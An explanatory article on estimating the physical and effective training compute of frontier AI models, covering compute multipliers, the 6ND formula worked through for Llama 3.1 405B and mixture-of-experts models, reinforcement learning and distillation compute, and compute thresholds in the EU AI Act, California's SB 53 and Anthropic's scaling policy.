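# Estimating the effective training compute of frontier AI models

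## What training compute and effective compute mean

Effective training compute is an estimate of how much computation went into training an AI model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Physical training compute is the unadjusted number of arithmetic operations the computers carried out. Physical compute alone is a poor way to compare models from different years, because newer methods reach the same performance with a fraction of the operations. Forecasters therefore multiply it by a compute multiplier, which is how many times as many operations the methods of some earlier date would have needed to reach the same performance. For most leading models, they have to estimate both the physical compute and the multiplier, because developers usually keep the details of their training runs secret for competitive reasons.

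### Training a model and measuring the result

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. A model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it goes through a body of text, trillions of tokens long for a recent model, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

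Post-training is all the training the developer does after that. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to a good result. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

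Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training an ordinary model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Because the totals are so large, people write them in powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP, which means 3.8 × 10^25.

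A FLOP count is a total, whereas FLOP/s is a speed. Nvidia's H100 chip runs at about 1e15 FLOP/s, or 3e22 FLOP in a year, by the reckoning in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Llama's training would thus have kept well over a thousand of these chips busy for a year at full speed. (One footnote in *GATE* glosses FLOP as operations per second, but the equations only make sense if it is a total.)

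Judging the effect of training compute requires a measure of performance. The oldest in regular use is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that the developer held out of training. Lower is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the newest models. Small differences in loss can separate very different models. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.91 lowers that number to 2.5.

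Loss figures can be compared only when they are measured on the same text, and OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase. The figures also leave out the effects of post-training. Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable, but it doesn't change the model's loss.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores the finished model. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, using item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale. According to the unofficial notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this works even when a model has results on only some of the tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154.

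### A curve that moves to the left

Suppose a developer trains a series of models by one fixed recipe, each with more compute than the last, and plots performance against compute. The points trace a rising curve. Now the developer improves the recipe, say by filtering the training data better, and trains a second series. Every level of performance now takes less compute, so the new curve lies to the left of the old one. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* uses this picture to define the quantity. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute multiplier, and

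effective training compute = physical training compute × compute multiplier.

If reaching some score took 1e25 FLOP with the old recipe and takes 2e24 FLOP with the new one, the multiplier is 5. A run of 1e25 FLOP with the new recipe performs as well as a run of 5e25 FLOP with the old one, so its effective compute is 5e25 FLOP. Effective compute measures this improvement as additional FLOP, even though it came from the recipe alone.

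"The old recipe" needs a baseline date, which is part of the unit. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the adjustment to inflation, because compute in 2012 and compute in 2019 differ the way dollars from different years do. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 1e25 physical FLOP, and methods improve threefold every year, a rate that many forecasters use.

| Baseline date | Compute multiplier | Effective training compute |
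|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1e25 FLOP |
| 2025 | 3 | 3e25 FLOP |
| 2023 | 27 | 2.7e26 FLOP |
| 2020 | 729 | 7.3e27 FLOP |

Every row describes the same model. Readers can't check a figure such as "7e27 effective FLOP" or compare it with another unless they know its baseline. Ratios are safer because they don't depend on the baseline, as long as both figures use the same one. For example, a 2024 model with the same 1e25 physical FLOP has a ninth of the 2026 model's effective compute under any baseline.

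### Where the multiplier comes from

People who write "effective compute" get the multiplier in at least three different ways, and the results can disagree for the same model.

The easiest way to estimate the multiplier is to count the years between the baseline date and the model's release and compound a yearly rate of progress over them, as in the table. Outsiders rely on this method because it requires no knowledge of how the developer trained the model. However, it gives every model released in the same month the same multiplier, which assumes that all labs have equally good software at any moment. The *Gradient Updates* post calls this assumption "clearly false", although its author had earlier co-written a paper in which progress depends only on time. If one lab's methods are a year ahead of another's and the true rate of progress is threefold a year, this method misstates the gap between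 them by a factor of three.

A developer with both recipes can instead measure the multiplier by training models with each and comparing the compute needed for equal performance. In *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI made this comparison for published systems. It found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a system from three years earlier at English-to-French translation with 1/61 of the training compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from one year earlier, with 1/8 of the compute.

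Measured multipliers are the most concrete kind, but they hold only at the scale of the experiment unless the two curves are parallel. The *Gradient Updates* post cites an experiment that compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier type of network. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16 FLOP. When the advantage changes with scale in this way, a multiplier is defined only for a particular scale and baseline.

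One can also estimate effective compute from the finished model's score, as the amount of compute the baseline methods would have needed to reach it. Dividing this by the physical compute, if known, gives the multiplier. The estimate reflects everything that helped the model, including better data and a lab's private techniques, as well as any performance the developer gave up for other goals. For example, two developers might share a recipe with a measured multiplier of 5 and use 1e25 FLOP each. One chooses the model size that performs best for that amount of compute. The other trains a much smaller model on far more text, accepting somewhat worse performance because small models are cheaper to run. Multiplying physical compute by 5 gives both models 5e25 effective FLOP. Working back from performance gives the smaller model less, perhaps 3e25, because a baseline run with that much compute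 and a well-chosen model size would have matched it.

An estimate of effective compute worked back from performance depends on the measure of performance used. Kaplan compared the pretraining losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. The later o3 has a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149, while GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scores only 137. GPT-4.5 therefore has the most effective compute of the group when judged by loss, but comes third when judged by the index. Most of the disagreement comes from reinforcement learning, which is reflected in the index but not in the pretraining loss, so an estimate of this kind has to state its measure of performance along with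 its baseline date.

### Forecasts, company policy and law

Forecasters use effective compute because it combines two trends, more hardware and better methods, into one number they can extrapolate. The most developed example is *GATE*, which measures compute in "effective FLOP" and software efficiency in effective FLOP per physical FLOP, which is the compute multiplier under another name. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which together produce a stock of effective compute. The amount used in the largest training run helps determine what share of economic tasks AI can do. Hardware research improves only newly bought chips, whereas software research increases the effective compute of every chip already installed.

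*GATE* also treats inference compute as a substitute for some training compute. In one example, it treats an AI system that has 1e30 effective FLOP of training and can use 100 times the usual inference compute as equivalent to one with 1e31 FLOP of training. *GATE* acknowledges that a single multiplier reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and doesn't capture how gains vary with scale.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a much smaller model with the same core. The model tries to predict the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, and its variables include an algorithmic multiplier that converts training compute into effective compute. The paper focuses on how progress would change if spending on compute grew more slowly, which requires separate variables for physical compute and methods.

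Anthropic once used effective compute to help decide which models needed comprehensive testing for dangerous abilities. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo that testing. A model qualified if it performed notably better on automated tests in risky domains, which the policy defined as an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements by time because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

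With methods improving threefold a year, a developer that never enlarged its training runs would reach the fourfold threshold in about fifteen months, and one that doubled its physical compute would reach it in under eight. The size of the multiplier therefore determined how often tests were required.

That rule no longer applies. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old chapter on capability assessment, which contained the fourfold trigger, has no counterpart in the table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) or of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in effect since July. Periodic risk reports now have their own chapter.

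Legislators have defined compute thresholds in physical operations. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither threshold involves a multiplier or a baseline date. This is practical because a developer can add up operations from its own records, even before the run is over, while a threshold in effective FLOP would first require everyone to agree on a baseline and a performance test.

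When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers have since come to rely on synthetic data, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and post-training for reasoning, and regulatory counts often miss the compute these use.

The meaning of a fixed physical compute threshold also changes as methods improve, because models just below it become more capable each year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts this and argues that regulators should use the threshold as a first filter to select models for notification and closer evaluation, and should update it over time. The change was clear by December 2026. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the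 frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that if a strong 2026 model took 3e26 FLOP, and methods that arrived after its pretraining give a further compute multiplier of about 3, the next developer would need only 1e26 FLOP to match it. The 3e26 figure and the multiplier are both Nesov's guesses.

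## Counting the operations in a dense model

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Its physical training compute follows approximately from two numbers, the parameter count N and the number of tokens processed in training, D:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training uses two of the six FLOP per parameter per token to make a prediction and the other four to calculate how to improve it. For a sparse model, N includes only the parameters active on each token.

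### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication by matrices, which are grids of parameters. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in Llama 3.1 405B. A smaller matrix that turns 1,000 numbers into 500 has 500,000 parameters. To get one output, the computer multiplies each of the 1,000 inputs by its own parameter and adds the products. All 500 outputs take 500,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or about a million FLOP. Each parameter is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition, so in a model with N parameters, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes 2N FLOP per token.

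The backward pass calculates gradients, which show how the loss would change if a number in the model changed slightly. It starts from the prediction and goes back through the layers. Write one forward step as Y = XW, where X holds the inputs for a batch of tokens, W the parameters and Y the outputs. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. Two multiplications follow:

gradient for the parameters = XᵀG

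gradient for the inputs = GWᵀ

The training software uses the first result to adjust W, and the second becomes the preceding layer's G. Both multiplications are the same size as XW, so each takes another two FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOP per token, and the two passes together take 6N. Training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the formula this way.

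Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but the software does it only once per batch. Llama's batches held 16 million tokens, so the added arithmetic per token is negligible.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the formula standard. The paper showed that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. It gives the formula as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of batches, so BS equals D.

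In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used 6ND as a compute budget. They trained over 400 models, fitted an equation for the loss in terms of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and looked for the lowest loss at a fixed budget. They concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), and Chinchilla performed better.

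### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published both inputs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.79e25 FLOP.

Meta's figure is also 3.8e25. The match confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence for the formula, because Meta probably used the same one. A fuller count that includes the attention operations described below would round to 3.9e25 or more. However, Meta doesn't explain its count, and one passage fits the formula less well. There, Meta gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best use of 3.8e25 FLOP, but 6ND gives 4.0e25 for that run.

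When a developer publishes a model's layer sizes but not its parameter count, adding up the entries in its matrices gives the count. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. Their feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, contain 330 billion parameters, and the attention matrices contain 72 billion. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add 4 billion, for a total of 406 billion. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, does the same calculation for the 70B version and gets 70.4 billion.

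### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is part of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from other tokens in the text. N includes attention's parameter matrices, but attention also compares tokens with each other and combines information from the relevant ones. These two steps multiply together numbers computed from the text and involve no parameters, so 6ND doesn't count them. The number of operations they require per token grows with the length of the context, the text that the model processes at once.

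For each token, each of these steps takes 2 × T × d FLOP per layer in the forward pass, where T is the context length and d is the width, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. Two steps, and a factor of three to include the backward pass, give 12 × T × d per layer. Llama has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of 8,192 tokens in its main training stage:

12 × 126 × 8,192 × 16,384 = 2.03e11 FLOP per token.

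That is 8.4% of the 2.43e12 given by 6N. It counts every pair of tokens, but the model predicts each token only from earlier ones, which on average make up half the context. The necessary work is therefore about half as much, or 4.2%. Kaplan and colleagues use the smaller value in their formula, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues count all pairs. Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, which lowers the necessary work further.

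| Count for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP per token | Total for 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND alone | 2.43e12 | 3.79e25 |
| 6ND plus attention to earlier tokens | 2.53e12 | 3.95e25 |
| 6ND plus attention between all pairs | 2.63e12 | 4.11e25 |
| NVIDIA's itemised count | 2.65e12 | 4.14e25 |

The last row uses a layer-by-layer formula that NVIDIA published for benchmarking its chips on this model. The formula counts all pairs. NVIDIA also sets the number of key-value heads, which determines the size of some attention matrices, to 16, while Meta's paper lists 8. The higher number adds about one percentage point.

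The table assumes 8,192-token contexts throughout, but Meta finished pretraining with a stage that extended the context to about 131,000 tokens. At that length, attention adds 67% to 6N, counting only attention to earlier tokens. Every 1% of the training tokens that Meta processed at full length would therefore raise the total by about 0.6%. As a rule of thumb for typical designs, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that the attention steps take T/(8d) times as many operations as the rest of the model, where T is the context length, d is the model's width, and all pairs of tokens are counted. The attention steps match the rest when the context is eight times the width, which for Llama is 131,072 tokens.

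Embeddings affect the count less in a large model. The input embedding is a table that stores a list of numbers for each token. Looking up a list takes no arithmetic, but 6ND counts six FLOP per token for every parameter in the table, which overstates Llama's total by about 0.5%. The output matrix, which scores every possible next token, does require multiplication, so 6ND counts it correctly.

Embeddings can be most of a small model's parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares parameter counts under different definitions. Excluding embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues do, lowers the count by 93.5% for a model of 5 million parameters but by only 8.4% for one of 902 million. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues include embeddings, so N and C stand for different quantities in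 the two best-known papers on the subject. An outsider who uses a fitted equation from either one has to use that paper's definitions.

Hoffmann and colleagues also checked 6ND against their own fuller count, which includes attention and embeddings. For six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Published totals can disagree by more than that. For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.0e23 FLOP and an earlier DeepMind calculation gave 5.76e23. Hoffmann and colleagues' calculation, which they describe as slightly more accurate, gave 6.3e23, 25% above the 6ND figure.

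Some operations use chip time but don't belong in the count. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates about 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. Many developers therefore store only some activations and recompute the rest when needed, which is called gradient checkpointing or activation checkpointing. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2N, so the chips would perform 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N.

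The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends leaving these repeated operations out of training compute, because they save memory without making the model more capable. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For Llama's main training stage, ignoring attention stays within this limit only if one counts attention to earlier tokens rather than between all pairs of tokens. Recomputation doesn't complicate the count for that stage, since Meta trained on 8,192-token contexts without activation checkpointing.

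### Estimating from chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

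For Llama 3.1 405B, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's training figures, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. This is the product of the first two terms, chips and time, and equals about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Meta trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which an H100 has a peak speed of 989e12 FLOP/s. It reports 430e12 FLOP/s per chip when using 8,192 chips and 400e12 when using 16,384. In the long-context stage the speed was 380e12. These speeds are 43%, 41% and 38% of the peak. Taking the middle one,

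30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 400e12 FLOP/s = 4.44e25 FLOP.

That is 17% more than 6ND gives, and known effects can explain the difference. Training wasn't continuous. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, mostly from hardware faults, and reports effective training time of just over 90% of elapsed time. If the reported hours include the lost time, and it was close to 10%, the estimate falls to 4.0e25. The reported speeds probably also include attention, as they do in NVIDIA's utilisation formula, so the estimate should be compared with 3.95e25 or 4.11e25. The two methods then agree to within a few percent. Meta doesn't give enough detail to confirm this breakdown, and the hours may also include some post-training.

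Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Llama's chip-hours and Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% give an estimate of 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP. Even measurements of the same model on the same type of chip can mislead. NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 reached 54–55% on 576 to 2,304 H100s. Applied to Meta's run, that rate gives about 6.0e25, nearly 60% above the 6ND estimate. NVIDIA timed only 50 training steps on a much smaller cluster, while Meta had to coordinate up to 16,384 chips for months.

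For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. It uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise, it multiplies parameters by tokens if it knows both, and estimates compute from chips and training time if it doesn't. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends using both methods where possible, to check one against the other. When Epoch AI did this for a few models, the two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

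Epoch AI also gives each estimate a confidence level. A "Confident" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. An estimate is still "Confident" if only the utilisation is guessed, but it is usually "Speculative" if the chips and training time are guessed too. Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", and knows that model's training time and hardware only from second-hand reports.

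The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate compute under the EU's AI Act. According to the news site PPC Land, developers may either count operations or track chip use, as long as the result is accurate to within 30%. Llama's training compute is nearly four times the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so none of the corrections above would change its status. But for a model whose 6ND comes to 9.5e24 FLOP, counting attention alone might push the total over the threshold.

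### Common mistakes

People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, partly because many authors write "FLOPs" for both. Meta's paper gives Llama's total as 3.8 × 10^25 "FLOPs" and each chip's speed as 400 "TFLOPs", meaning 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Older papers add to the confusion by reporting totals in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Llama's training took about 440,000 petaflop/s-days.

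Counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation halves the result, to 1.9e25 for Llama. The mistake is easy to make because chips often carry out the pair as a single instruction, and some software for measuring compute counts it as one operation. Chip makers count two operations when they state peak speeds, so an estimate based on one can't be compared with those speeds, or with a legal threshold based on two.

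D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. If a developer trains on a dataset of 5 trillion tokens four times, D is 20 trillion. The standard training run in Kaplan and colleagues' study processed 250,000 batches of 524,288 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total, from a dataset of about 23 billion. Using the dataset's size for D would understate that run's compute by a factor of almost six.

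The peak speed used in the hardware method has to match the number format used in training. An H100 can perform 1,979e12 FLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, which is twice its BF16 speed. Multiplying Llama's chip-hours by the FP8 peak and a utilisation of 40% gives 8.8e25 FLOP, more than double the 6ND estimate. Data sheets may also list a higher speed that assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the multiplications. Epoch AI advises against using that speed because sparsity is relevant only when running a finished model. If a developer doesn't state the format, the uncertainty can be large. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single chip for a week, Epoch AI estimates that the missing details about number format and chip settings could change the result by a factor of four.

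Epoch AI and the Frontier Model Forum both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the number format matters only for finding the right peak speed. A developer that switches to FP8 can therefore perform up to twice as many FLOP in the same chip-hours, but 6ND stays the same for a given model and dataset.

Chip-hours can also cover more than one model. Training the 8B, 70B and 405B models in the Llama 3.1 family took 39.3 million chip-hours. Assigning all of those hours to the 405B model would raise its hardware estimate from 4.4e25 to 5.7e25 FLOP.

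## Sparse models, distillation and reinforcement learning

Many of the strongest open models are sparse, and developers train them further after pretraining, often on text generated by other models. The 6ND formula still works for these models if N is the right parameter count, but a total that covers only pretraining can miss a large part of the compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and the rest stay idle. The chips must hold every parameter in memory, but they do arithmetic only with the active ones, so N in 6ND is the number of active parameters.

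The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.29e24 FLOP.

Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count gives 5.96e25 FLOP, 18 times too much. That figure would place the model well above Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute. It would also place DeepSeek-V3 above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, when the model is actually below it.

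The chip-hours rule out the higher total. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. A total of 3.29e24 FLOP works out to 343e12 FLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the peak for FP8, the format DeepSeek used for much of the work. The higher total would require about 6,200e12 FLOP/s per chip, three times the FP8 peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and gets 2.9e24 FLOP, 12% below the 6ND figure.

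*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) discloses the same inputs for two newer open models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) gives them for Trinity Large, which used the company's data.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3e24 | 6.0e25 |
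| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 32T | 2.5e24 | 5.5e25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 33T | 9.7e24 | 3.2e26 |
| Trinity Large | 400B | 13B | 17T | 1.3e24 | 4.1e25 |

The error grows with the model's sparsity and reaches a factor of 33 for V4-Pro. V4-Pro's correct figure is only 3% below the EU threshold. Either attention between tokens, which 6ND leaves out, or post-training could easily raise it above the threshold.

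If a developer publishes only a model's total parameter count and its number of experts, multiplying the total by the fraction of experts used per token doesn't give the active count. V4-Pro uses 6 of the 384 routed experts in each layer, and 6/384 of its 1.6 trillion parameters is 25 billion, about half the actual active count. The estimate is too low because every token also passes through a shared expert and the attention matrices.

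### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with rollouts, the model's own attempts at each problem, which a checking program or another model then scores. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. Many developers also run the rollouts through a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage, to stop the new model from drifting too far from it. That takes another 2N. The update is an ordinary training step at 6N. The total is therefore

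2N × tokens generated + 2N × tokens the reference model reads + 6N × tokens in updates.

When the developer trains once on every sample, the three token counts are equal and reinforcement learning takes 10N FLOP per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this count, including prompt tokens, and reduces it to 8N if there is no reference model. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, a trillion rollout tokens at 10N would take 3.7e23 FLOP, or 11% of its pretraining compute.

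Published totals follow different conventions. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N FLOP per token, while *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6N and leaves out generation. The same trillion tokens would total 3.0e23 FLOP under the first convention and 2.2e23 under the second.

When the developer discards or reuses samples, the number of tokens sampled differs from the number used in updates, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts them separately. Discarding a sample saves only the update compute, and reusing one adds another update without new generation. In the table, the developer discards samples before the reference model processes them and stores the reference model's results for reuse.

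| Treatment of samples | Generation | Reference model | Update | FLOP per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train once on all | 2N | 2N | 6N | 10N |
| Discard three quarters | 2N | 0.5N | 1.5N | 4N |
| Train twice on all | 2N | 2N | 12N | 16N |

Discarding three quarters of the samples reduces the compute per generated token but raises the compute per token kept to 16N FLOP. On hard problems, generation can use most of the compute. If a model needs 20 attempts of D tokens each to produce one correct solution, the attempts take 40ND FLOP, compared with 6ND for training once on the solution.

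Scoring the rollouts can add a fourth term. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), scoring takes negligible compute when a simple rule checks the answer but substantial compute when a learned reward model does. A reward model the same size as the trained model would add 2N if it read every rollout once, bringing the total to 12N.

Attention matters more here than in pretraining because rollouts can be very long. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that in a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion. Most of V3.2's arithmetic at that length must therefore be attention, which 2N doesn't include.

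### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

The most detailed disclosure from 2025 is for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3's base. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the 2.79 million that DeepSeek-V3 took.

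The share in FLOP is probably lower, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text at low utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining. At 5–20%, R1's GPU-hours come to 2.6e22–1.0e23 FLOP, or 0.8–3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%, which would halve the upper figure and cut the lower one to a fifth.

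Smaller projects also report low shares for reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours of it out of about 53,000, or 1.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, took 32%. In a cost estimate, Epoch AI guessed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model.

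Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has since reported much higher shares. In February 2026, its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a coding model whose post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model as the previous version. If the 20-fold refers to compute and reinforcement learning made up nearly all the post-training, the previous version's share was already around 5% of pretraining or more, similar to R1's. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The 85% includes further pretraining, so it is only an upper limit for reinforcement learning.

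Cursor's shares of compute for reinforcement learning are probably a poor guide to those at the largest labs. The company specialises in coding and started from finished base models, and the same amount of reinforcement learning would be a smaller share for a lab that had pretrained a larger model. Still, it makes sense for the share to grow as budgets rise. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and puzzles to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters and one try at each puzzle, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With 16 tries, reinforcement learning helped less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Chess puzzles have answers a program can check exactly, so the percentages may not carry over to general language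 models.

There is too little public evidence to determine the share for a closed frontier model in 2026. An estimate based on pretraining alone might be nearly right, or it might be half the true total if the developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If Cursor's 85% applied, the total would be 6.7 times the base model's compute.

### Distillation and synthetic data

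In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Synthetic data is, more broadly, any training text that a model wrote or rewrote. *The sample efficiency black hole* points out that reinforcement learning also fits this description, because the developer spends compute to find good attempts and then trains on them. The compute count for reinforcement learning normally includes generating the attempts, but when a separate model writes the text in advance, the reported total often covers only the student's training compute (6ND).

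*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows both conventions in a single calculation. One method it examines trains a student of about 7 billion parameters on seven of its own attempts at each problem and one solution from an expert model. The paper counts 8ND for the attempts but 6ND for the expert's solution, a total of 1.04e15 FLOP per problem. The solution is about 4,200 tokens long, so training on it took 1.8e14 FLOP. If the expert has 37 billion active parameters, writing the solution took another 3.1e14 FLOP, which would raise the total by 30%. In general, writing a token takes more compute than training on it when the teacher has over three times as many active parameters as the student.

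Including the teacher's own training raises the estimate far more. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, all written by a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3.

| Compute included | Total FLOP | Relative to the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8e22 | 1 |
| Student's training and teacher's writing | 1.2e23 | 2.5 |
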